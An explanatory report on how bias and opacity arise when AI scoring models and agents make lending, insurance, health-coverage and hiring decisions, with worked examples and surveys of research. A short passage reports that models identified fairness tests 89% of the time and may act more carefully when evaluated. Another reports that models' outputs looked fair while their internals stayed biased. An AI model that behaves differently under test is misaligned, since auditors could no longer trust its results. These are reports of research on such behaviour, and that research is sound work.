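# Bias and explainability when AI makes decisions in regulated, high-stakes industries

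## What is being decided, by what kind of system, and what the law calls bias

Banks, insurers, health plans and employers decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, which treatments a plan will pay for and who gets an interview. Anti-discrimination law governs many of these decisions, and in some cases the firm must also give the person its reasons. Statistical scores have guided such decisions for decades. More recently, firms have begun to use AI agents. These are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over many steps, calling other software and using the results.

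An AI system can treat groups of people unequally even if nobody intended it to, and the people who run it may be unable to find out why it made a particular decision. Researchers, regulators and firms disagree about what to require before such a system may make decisions. Some want a model simple enough for a person to understand. Others would accept an opaque system if there were an explanation of each decision, good test results, or a person who makes the final decision.

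### The decisions and what a wrong one costs

Lenders decide whether to grant credit and on what terms. An applicant they wrongly reject may go without the car she needs for work, or borrow from a lender that charges more. A wrong approval can also hurt her by leaving her with a debt she cannot repay. Insurers decide what premium to charge and, after a loss, whether to pay the claim. A mistake about a claim affects the customer when she is least able to absorb it. Employers decide whom to interview and hire, and a rejected candidate loses wages and often never learns why she was rejected.

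The fourth decision, less familiar outside the United States, is whether a health insurer will pay for the care that a patient's medical team recommends. NORC (2024), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, calls the process of deciding this "utilisation management". When the insurer requires approval before treatment, the process is called prior authorisation. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to US state insurance legislators, reported the effects of denied care on patients: 24% could not get the recommended care, 24% saw their health decline, and 55% paid more than they had expected. These figures cover denials in general, whether or not AI was involved. Carroll also reported that 61% of physicians worry that AI is raising or will raise denial rates, though this figure measures physicians' opinions rather than denials.

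### Scorecards, models and agents

The points-based scorecard is the oldest system now in use. Suppose a lender gives an applicant 55 points for a clean payment record over two years but only 20 if she missed one payment, 40 points for using less than a third of her card limits, and 30 for three years in the same job. It approves applicants who score at least 100. An applicant with one missed payment who meets the other two conditions scores 90 and is rejected, and anyone can work out by hand that the missed payment lowered her score by 35 points.

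The points usually come from data. The lender fits a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the odds of repayment from past loans, and rescales the result:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

If the lender wants every 20 points to double the odds of repayment, the factor is 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9. The 35 points in the example then correspond to odds about 3.4 times lower.

A more complex machine-learned model also produces a single number, such as an 8% chance of default, but doesn't calculate it from a table of points. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters until it reliably reproduces those outcomes. One common type, gradient-boosted trees, adds up hundreds of small decision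 trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A missed payment may then matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for another, depending on the rest of the file. The report also counts logistic regression as machine learning, so a scorecard may itself be a machine-learned model. In practice, it differs from the more complex models because a person can follow its arithmetic.

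*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model surrounded by modules for perception (taking in data), reasoning and action, with memory to carry information from one step to the next. The paper uses "agentic system" only for several such agents working together. *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market survey by the non-profit research group FinRegLab, stresses that firms can set these systems up to make and execute decisions without ongoing human engagement.

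### An agent at work on a loan file

A hypothetical lender offers personal loans. Its AI agent collects documents, queries a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing), scores the file, and approves or rejects the loan. One applicant states an income of $3,900 a month and uploads a payslip.

The agent works in a loop of observing, reasoning, calling tools and updating its notes. Software first puts the application, the text of the payslip, the lender's instructions and a list of available tools into the language model's input. The model then reasons by generating text, noting that the payslip shows only $3,100 and that bank statements might account for the rest. Next it calls a tool by outputting a structured request, which ordinary software carries out, here by asking the applicant for statements. The statements show $800 a month from a second job. The agent records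 a verified income of $3,900 in its notes, and the loop starts again with the new notes included in the input. On the second pass it queries the bureau. On the third it sends the assembled file to a scoring model, which returns a 9% chance of default. The agent approves the loan because the score is below the lender's 10% cut-off.

If the agent had not asked for the bank statements, it would have recorded an income of $3,100. The same scoring model might then have returned 12%, and the applicant would not have received the loan. A lender that tests only the scoring model can therefore miss much of what decides the case, because the agent's earlier choices determine the model's inputs.

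### How far the system may go alone

Decision authority is how much a firm lets a system do without a person. At the lowest level, the system recommends and an employee decides. At the next level, the system decides, but an employee can stop or reverse the result. At the highest level, it both decides and acts, as when the invented lender's agent sends the rejection or releases the money itself. A firm can grant different levels of authority for approvals and refusals. California's 2024 law on health plans, as Carroll summarises it, limits refusals by barring an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying services on grounds of medical necessity.

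How much authority do agents hold today? Vendors' answers are of little use here, and banks' own need care. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, warn that claims of AI adoption lack a clear definition and deserve a pinch of salt. The best evidence comes from British regulators. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth joint survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports its figures on agents. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions. Among those 105:

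| What the firm lets agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares overlap because a firm can run several agents. Supporting a decision corresponds to recommending, and acting with human approval is close to deciding subject to review. Acting within preset rules is harder to place, because it could describe an agent that files documents by a rule or one that rejects everyone below a cut-off. DIGIT reports that, in the same survey, at most 9% of firms foresaw agents placing trades, starting payments or signing off on outcomes for customers, even when plans for the coming year were included.

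The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also gave a figure of about 2% for full autonomy. As The Stack reported, the earlier figure was a share of all AI use cases, whereas the later one is a share of firms using agents, so the match does not show that autonomy stayed the same over the two years.

The picture is similar worldwide, though the evidence is weaker. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% were piloting or running agentic AI, with 23% past the pilot stage. In credit risk and underwriting, 54% were using or piloting AI of any type, including ordinary scoring models. Firms volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, so keen adopters are probably overrepresented. Among the firms most advanced in AI, 71% reported using it in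 human resources, compared with 36% of the rest, but this is only weak evidence about employment decisions because human resources includes much besides hiring.

For US health insurance, the main source is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that 70% of insurers have AI in production in the category that includes utilisation management, 62% in deciding claims, 37% in pricing and plan design, and 29% in prior authorisation. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), drawing on NAIC's survey of 93 insurers, puts the prior authorisation figure at 68% for companies selling individual major medical cover. That figure includes companies that were only exploring such use,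 which probably explains much of the gap. Neither figure shows whether the software could refuse care by itself.

So models already score and sort people on a large scale, while agents mostly prepare work for someone else to decide. The invented lender, whose agent approves and rejects applications alone, is well ahead of common practice, though that may change. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, which looks at retail finance to 2030 and beyond, expects a shift from human-led services to continuous ones that customers delegate to AI. Meanwhile, about two-thirds of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey were not monitoring their AI for bias.

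### What the law calls bias

US law recognises two forms of discrimination, and the clearest statements of them come from employment law. Both concern protected groups, people the law protects because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate treatment, as the law firm Ogletree describes it, occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The invented lender would do the equivalent if it told its agent to demand extra documents from women.

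Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, even if no one intended it. A requirement of three years in the same job might do this if the protected group changes jobs more often. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, the worker must first show that a practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

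To see whether a disparity exists, analysts begin with rates. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the invented lender, and the agent approves 600 and 420 of them. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.42. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group:

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Because the lender approves 60% of group A, it would need to approve at least 480 people from group B to reach that ratio, 60 more than it did. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which have set the standard for defensible hiring tests since 1978, according to an analysis on Mondaq. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), however, has declared that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional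 reading of Title VII. The rule was written for hiring, so it is at most a screening test when applied to lending.

It is also crude. With ten applicants in each group, approvals of six and four give a ratio of 0.67, which fails, yet chance could easily produce that gap because it is less than one standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). With 1,000 in each group, approvals of 600 and 510 give a ratio of 0.85, which passes, though the gap is about four standard errors and almost certainly not due to chance. The invented lender's gap is about eight standard errors. The result can also depend on whether the analyst counts approvals or rejections. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the approval ratio is 0.97, which passes easily, but the second group's rejection rate is two and a half times the first's.

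The ratio also doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law, though a value of 0.70 gives the lender a reason to investigate. The ratio doesn't account for differences in income or debts between the two groups' applicants, or for whether the lender had a good reason for its rule. Ogletree points out that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a third theory of discrimination, and that data can also help prove disparate treatment.

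The lender has a separate duty to each person it turns down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a US lender must send a rejected applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the rejection or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The lender can cite "card balances too high relative to limits" as a reason, but it can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The invented lender must send 980 of these notices, 400 to group A and 580 to group B. The reasons it gives each applicant, in the notice or on request, must be the ones that actually applied to her file.

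### Biased or merely wrong, readable or explained afterwards

A decision can be wrong without being biased. When the agent misreads a smudged payslip and rejects a sound applicant, the error is no sign of bias if such errors affect all groups equally. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 100 good applicants. If 50 come from each of two groups, the lender has a quality problem. If 20 come from group A and 80 from group B, perhaps because the agent misreads payslips from employers where group B mostly works, the lender also has a bias problem. The harder case is a model that predicts repayment accurately for both groups but approves them at very different rates because their finances differ. This can count as disparate impact even if every forecast is correct, and the question is then whether the lender's purpose justifies its approval rule.

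Zhu and colleagues draw a similar distinction for explanations, between models that are transparent by design and "post hoc" techniques, which try to explain a finished black-box model without altering its internals. The scorecard is transparent because the total points determine the decision, and the applicant who scored 90 can check the sum. To explain gradient-boosted trees, the lender has to run a second procedure. One option is feature attribution, which divides the model's output among its inputs. Another is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered the result. Either may be accurate, but because each comes from a separate method, it can be wrong even when the model works exactly as built.

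An agent fits neither description neatly. If the invented lender replaced its scoring model with the scorecard, every point would be visible, but the language model would still choose which applicants to ask for bank statements.

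## How bias enters a decision system without anyone intending it

The invented lender's agent approved 60% of group A and 42% of group B, though nobody told it to treat them differently. Part of a gap like that can come from ordinary design choices. Bias can enter when a developer picks an outcome to predict, decides which inputs to use or gathers past cases. It can also come from the language model the agent depends on, which another company trained on general text.

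### A target that stands in for something else

A model learns to predict its target, the outcome recorded in the training data. Firms often can't easily measure what they want to know, so developers substitute data already on file. For example, an employer looking for good workers may use supervisors' ratings. If the substitute is less accurate for one group, a model that predicts it well will reproduce the error.

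The best-documented case comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically.

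At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attributed this gap to barriers such as transport, work and distrust of the health system, and possibly to discrimination by doctors. Lower costs led to lower scores, so Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to qualify.

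To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on illnesses recorded after the prediction, which no model could have used, so 46.5% is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what a new model would achieve. To estimate the latter, the researchers trained new models without race as an input. The top-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was cost and 26.7% Black when it was active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined health with cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

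A flawed target also changes which inputs a model should include. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this in the same software. Suppose living far from a hospital predicts low spending but not good health. Adding distance to the model would then improve the cost forecast but worsen the ranking of patients by need.

### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

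The care-management algorithm was biased even though it had no record of race. A lender's model can also be biased after the lender deletes race from its files, because the remaining inputs may include a proxy, meaning an input that carries information about a protected trait.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the invented lender. In group A, 800 live in the west of the city and 200 in the east, and in group B the numbers are reversed. Among past borrowers, 8% in the west and 12% in the east defaulted. A model that uses only the postcode, and rejects anyone whose predicted default risk is above 10%, approves everyone in the west and rejects everyone in the east. It approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.25. If the lender deletes the postcode as well, the model may recover much of the same information from an applicant's employer or bank branch.

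The lender can't delete every input that correlates with race, because some of them are among its best predictors of repayment. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that minority applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage, and that government underwriting software approves them less often than White applicants even though it doesn't use race. Observable risk factors explain all but one or two percentage points of the gap in lenders' denials, and the paper attributes at least some of this remainder to risk factors missing from the data. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) leaves more room for discrimination. Using applications from 2018 and 2019, it finds that credit score, debt and down payment matter a great deal but don't explain the whole disparity. For several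 groups, even a missing factor as informative as the credit score would not close the gap.

### Thin data and uneven measurement

A model fits the cases it has, and if most of them come from one group, that group's patterns dominate. Suppose the lender's records include 950 borrowers from group A who had a recent gap in employment, of whom 12% defaulted. They also include 200 such borrowers from group B, of whom only 4% defaulted, perhaps because many of them do seasonal work. If nothing in the file distinguishes a seasonal gap from any other, the model learns the pooled rate:

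(114 + 8) / (950 + 200) = 10.6%

The pooled default rate is above the 10% cut-off, so the model rejects everyone with a gap, including group B's applicants, whose real risk is well below the cut-off. If the records had held 950 borrowers from each group, and each group's default rate had stayed the same, the pooled rate would have been 8%. The model would then have approved everyone with a gap, and the error would have benefited group A's applicants.

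Recording seasonal work would help if there were enough cases to learn from. With only 25 seasonal workers on file, one extra default would raise their estimated default rate by four percentage points. Lenders' records also show repayment only for people who got a loan, a problem known as selective labels. A feedback loop can form if the model's own approvals supply its next training data.

Collecting more records doesn't help when the measurement differs between groups. The agent that misreads payslips from group B's employers would make the same mistake on a million payslips. A medical example is the British use of ethnicity-based corrections in equations that estimate kidney function. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* explains that critics questioned the corrections because they could alter Black patients' estimates and so affect their referral to specialists or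 eligibility for a transplant. The equations are not an AI system, but a model trained on their results would inherit any errors in them.

### What a language model learns from general text

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. If that text often mentions a disease together with one racial group, the model will tend to link the two, whether or not medical statistics support this. Nobody chooses these associations, and a bank or hospital that buys the model has no list of them.

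Bias is easy to see when a model writes freely. When asked to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, GPT-4 described a Black patient 97% of the time, according to a study cited in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. Models that reason before answering have the same tendency. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* analyzed 36,000 patient descriptions, covering 18 conditions, written by OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Compared with US statistics, o3-mini misrepresented at least one racial group by more than 20% in 14 of the conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 16.

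Developers give their models further training to avoid biased answers, but this may hide an association without removing it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) gave Google's Gemma-3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name. Approval rates and the model's confidence were the same for both. Inside the model, however, the numerical difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer. Amplifying that difference and adding it back at the middle layers reversed nearly all the decisions in one direction but had little effect in the other. In another model, Qwen2.5, the stronger effect was in the opposite direction.

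No applicant can do this to a lender's model, and the researchers multiplied the average difference by as much as 40. But they also produced bias in a more ordinary way, by having a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly. It found wordings that contained no request for a biased result but still disadvantaged applicants with Black names. A lender that rewords its instructions could conceivably do the same by accident.

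### Experiments in lending

Most of the evidence on language models comes from paired tests, in which researchers submit two files that differ only in a protected trait, or a signal of it, and compare the decisions. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real US mortgage applications. Each application had six versions, which labelled the applicant Black or White and gave one of three credit scores. For each version, the model had to decide whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

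The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants and set Black applicants' interest rates 0.35 points higher. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points had the same effect on approval. Across the leading models of April 2024, the average equivalent was about 52 points. Lenders would rarely tell a model an applicant's race, so another test indicated race only through names. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 0.10. When race was stated, an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap by about 60%.

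That experiment is dated, since lenders can now buy far more capable models, but *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) found larger gaps, though in small models. It tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 8,373 real applications. Each application appeared once with its actual neighbourhood, where a minority group was concentrated, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The widest gap was in Llama-3.1-8B, which denied 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York State and 34.0% of the same applications with the White neighbourhood substituted. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in decisions but still gave more reasons for denial in the minority version.

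Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help here and sometimes widened the gap, so the short instruction that worked for Bowen and colleagues may not work on another model. However, the 2026 prompt states the percentage of minority residents outright, which makes the proxy unusually obvious. Real lenders had also denied all of the applications used, so the gaps may not hold for a normal mix of applicants.

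Results differ for newer and larger models when names are the only demographic signal. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about lending, medical triage and hiring to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. When models rated job applications one at a time, they still leaned slightly towards Black names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about as much as any demographic signal changed it.

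This null result does not rule out a small penalty in lending and triage, where the ranking tests were too imprecise to exclude one. Models may also behave more carefully under test, and when asked an open question about the purpose of the simplest tests, these models identified them as fairness tests 89% of the time. The researchers therefore disguised some ranking tests by mixing strong and weak applications. The models identified these as fairness tests only 2% of the time, and there was still no group difference.

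### Experiments in medicine

Results vary similarly across medical studies, and even the direction of the disparity changes. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest early study, which Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each with 32 patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Some labels for LGBTQIA+ patients led the models to recommend mental health assessments six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. Patients labelled as high-income received more recommendations for advanced scans.

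*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested twelve models on 100 invented cases of dizziness. This time, the rate of referrals for mental health care fell for some groups, by 12.2 percentage points for Black transgender women and 7.7 for homeless patients. The models also recommended slightly more brain scans for low-income patients. The symptoms and models differed from those in the earlier study, so the drop in referrals isn't a clean reversal over time. The gaps narrowed when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that a patient's background affects the output most when the medical facts leave the answer uncertain.

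AI models could inherit bias in pain treatment, because US doctors have long undertreated minority patients' pain. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models on 56 cases, varying the patient's race and sex by label or by name. None of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction across the whole set. The few differences that remained significant after correction within a single model favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered much more. Depending on the model, the same White male reference patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. The results for opioids are less conclusive than those for pain ratings, because the first part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

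Other 2026 work finds disparities that help the disadvantaged group. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), three models rated identical symptoms as more or less urgent depending on the patient's socioeconomic status. The paper calls the direction of this effect protective and attributes it to assumptions about access to care. A ZIP code alone had a reliable effect in only one of the models. Developers' attempts to suppress bias may sometimes overcorrect, as some studies cited by Tripathy and Buckmann found. Favoring the disadvantaged group could still create legal risk for a regulated firm, because making a decision depend on race can be disparate treatment whichever group benefits.

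Some recent models still treat demographic groups differently. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found ten significant demographic differences in accuracy under a basic prompt. None remained when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In dental X-rays, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found that demographic cues had statistically reliable effects on the recommendations of three commercial models, but the largest effect was under 6% of the distance between one answer category and the next. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared ten open models on children's emergency cases and found that neither larger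 size nor medical training guaranteed less bias.

The newer results make it hard to defend a general claim that language models discriminate against minorities, or that they no longer do, because the outcome depends on the model, the prompt and how the file signals minority status. These studies also ask a model a single question, whereas an agent makes a series of choices about what to check and whom to ask, and a small difference at each step could add up.

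### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

A paired test changes one detail in a file and keeps the rest fixed. Real groups also differ in income, debts and health, so a firm comparing their outcomes has to decide what counts as equal treatment, and common measures of it conflict with each other.

The conflict became public over COMPAS, a score that US courts used to assess whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were compatible, and that one followed from the other because the groups had different reoffending rates. Her identity is:

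FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In lending, the terms mean the following:

- p is the share of a group's applicants who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of applicants flagged as likely defaulters who would in fact default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good applicants whom it wrongly flags.

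Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups, one with a default rate of 30% and the other 15%. For every 1,000 applicants:

| | 30% default rate | 15% default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 150 |
| Would-be defaulters flagged (70%) | 210 | 105 |
| Good applicants flagged | 140 | 70 |
| All good applicants | 700 | 850 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.2% |

The third row follows from the PPV, because the 210 correct flags must be 60% of all flags, which gives a total of 350. A good applicant in the first group is therefore more than twice as likely to be turned away as one in the second, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. If the lender rejects everyone flagged, it approves 65% of the first group and 82.5% of the second. The impact ratio is then 0.79, just below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

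The lender could lower the first group's false positive rate to 8.2%, but then the PPV or the FNR would have to change. If it kept the PPV at 0.6, the model would miss 71% of that group's defaulters instead of 30%. If it kept the FNR at 0.3, the PPV would rise to about 0.78, and a flag would no longer indicate the same risk of default in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, without assuming a cut-off. A score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal default rates. The first condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 20% of the people with a score of 20% default in each group. The other two are balance conditions, which require that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups,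 and that people who would default do too. The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software. A score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the default rates are nearly equal.

The theorem doesn't show that the conflict is always large, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower bound on its size. If each group's average score equals its default rate, the imbalance in average scores, weighted across defaulters and repayers, must be at least the gap in default rates times the score's average error. Better prediction therefore lowers the minimum. With a 15-percentage-point gap and an average error of 0.3, the minimum is 0.045, or 4.5 points on a 100-point scale.

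Changing the theorem's assumptions can also provide a way around it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work that requires the scores to be calibrated but only the final decisions to have equal error rates, which is possible under certain conditions. It also reports that equal error rates and equal PPV can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. By Chouldechova's identity, that can happen with imperfect prediction only if the behaviour being predicted becomes equally common in both groups, which a lender can't count on when it sets this year's cut-off.

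Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. The choice depends on which mistakes matter most. With equal false positive rates, creditworthy applicants in both groups are equally likely to be wrongly rejected, while calibration lets the lender treat the same score as the same risk in either group.

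## How bias and errors grow once the system acts and conditions change

Fairness measures describe one set of applicants at one moment. A lender may find similar error rates in two groups before it releases a model, but the rates may differ a year later. The applicants or the economy may have changed by then, and the lender's own decisions determine which new data it gets. An AI agent adds more ways for a small mistake to grow, because it takes many steps on each file and may keep notes from one file to the next.

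### Drift

Drift is a change, after a model is trained, in the people it assesses, the conditions or the link between inputs and outcomes. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of applicants changes but people with the same file still repay at the same rate. For example, the hypothetical lender might start advertising to recent immigrants, whose credit records are short. Its model saw few such files in training, so most of the new errors would fall on these applicants.

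In prior shift, the overall default rate changes, while defaulters and repayers each look much as they did before. A recession can have roughly this effect. If the layoffs start at the employers where group B mostly works, defaults rise in group B first. The model keeps approving loans based on its old estimates, which harms borrowers by leaving them with debts they can't repay.

Concept drift occurs when the same applicant data starts to predict a different outcome. For example, three years in one job may have predicted repayment when most people had permanent contracts. Suppose group B moves into contract work earlier than group A and earns just as much. Job tenure then stops predicting repayment in group B, so the model rejects creditworthy applicants from that group while its decisions about group A remain accurate.

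An overall average can hide any of these changes. If group B makes up 10% of applicants and both groups have a 10% error rate, doubling group B's error rate raises the overall rate to only 11%. The lender has to monitor each group separately to notice the increase.

### Selective labels

A model can also stay wrong when nothing around it changes, because a lender learns whether an applicant repays only by lending to her. Suppose the invented lender adds a loan with a higher interest rate and approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 75%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives everyone in a group the same estimate. It is wrong by ten percentage points about both groups, in opposite directions:

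| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Model's estimate | 80% | 70% |
| Decision | Lend to all 1,000 | Lend to nobody |
| What the lender observes | 700 repay, 300 default | Nothing |
| Estimate after retraining | About 70% | Still 70% |

After the 300 defaults, the lender corrects its overestimate of group A and starts refusing that group too. It can't discover that it underestimated group B, because it never lends to them and so never sees them repay. It keeps refusing group B, although lending to them would have been good business.

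Fairness tests have the same limitation. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a measure based only on accepted people's outcomes misses disparities among the rejected. Approval rates don't depend on repayment data, so the lender can see that it approves nobody in group B. But it can't see that 800 of the 1,000 people it rejected would have repaid, and its own estimates make the refusals look justified. Most real lenders would lend to group B's strongest applicants, but those applicants' repayments reveal little about the people just below the cut-off.

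Lenders have partial remedies. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference", which fills in the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from the known ones. This helps only if the rejected applicants resemble the accepted ones in the way the method assumes. If the lender filled the gap with its own model's estimates, it would only reproduce the model's 70% estimate. A more reliable method is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would reject. Of 100 such borrowers from group B, about 80 would repay, which is just over two standard errors above the 70 that the model predicts. The lender would have to accept about 20 defaults to find this out. It may also learn something from credit bureau records if some rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere.

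A language model that learns from the results of its own choices can have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game from an earlier psychology experiment. In each of 40 rounds, the player filled a job with a candidate from one of four invented groups and learned only whether that person succeeded. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job. The researchers scored how strongly each player sorted the groups into different types of job, on a scale from 0 (an even spread) to 2 (complete separation). Random assignment scored 0.25, human players scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39.

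The groups ended up in different jobs in different runs, so the models were probably reacting to early results in the game rather than repeating stereotypes from their training text. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated workplaces, where strong links between particular people and particular jobs emerged within single runs but averaged out across them. In the hiring game, newer and larger models sorted the groups more. Instructing the model to value diversity was the most effective remedy. The game makes sorting unusually attractive because all groups succeed equally often, so a player loses nothing by repeating early successes.

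### Feedback loops

Selective labels can leave an error in place indefinitely, and a feedback loop can make it grow. In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data on which it is later trained or judged. The standard example comes from policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models a city that sends patrols to each district in proportion to its recorded crimes, then adds whatever the patrols find to the record.

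Suppose district A has 10% more crime than district B, and the record starts with 100 crimes in each. Equal patrols might then find 55 crimes in A and 50 in B, which brings the record to 155 and 150. A now gets slightly more patrols, and because it also has more crime, its share of the new findings is larger than its share of the record. The ratio of A's new findings to B's is always 1.1 times their ratio in the record, so A's share of the record keeps growing. Eventually almost every patrol goes to A, although it has only 10% more crime. Even if the two districts have equal crime, a chance lead in the early findings can persist.

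The invented lender's agent could create such a loop with its document checks. If it asks for bank statements more often in neighbourhoods where it has found discrepancies before, it will find more of them there, even if people elsewhere misstate their income just as often. Ensign and colleagues proposed giving less weight to findings from places that police search heavily, which makes the record track the true rates. Crime reports from residents weaken the loop but don't eliminate it.

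### Predictions that change the outcome

Patrols in that model change the record of crime but not the amount of crime. Some predictions also change the outcome. If a lender charges more interest to people it considers risky, the higher payments make them more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this a general form. Once a model with parameters θ is in use, people react to it, and the result is a new population of cases, D(θ). The lender retrains on those cases, people react again, and the process may settle at a stable point θ*:

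θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on cases drawn from D(θ*)

A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and people react weakly enough to changes in the model.

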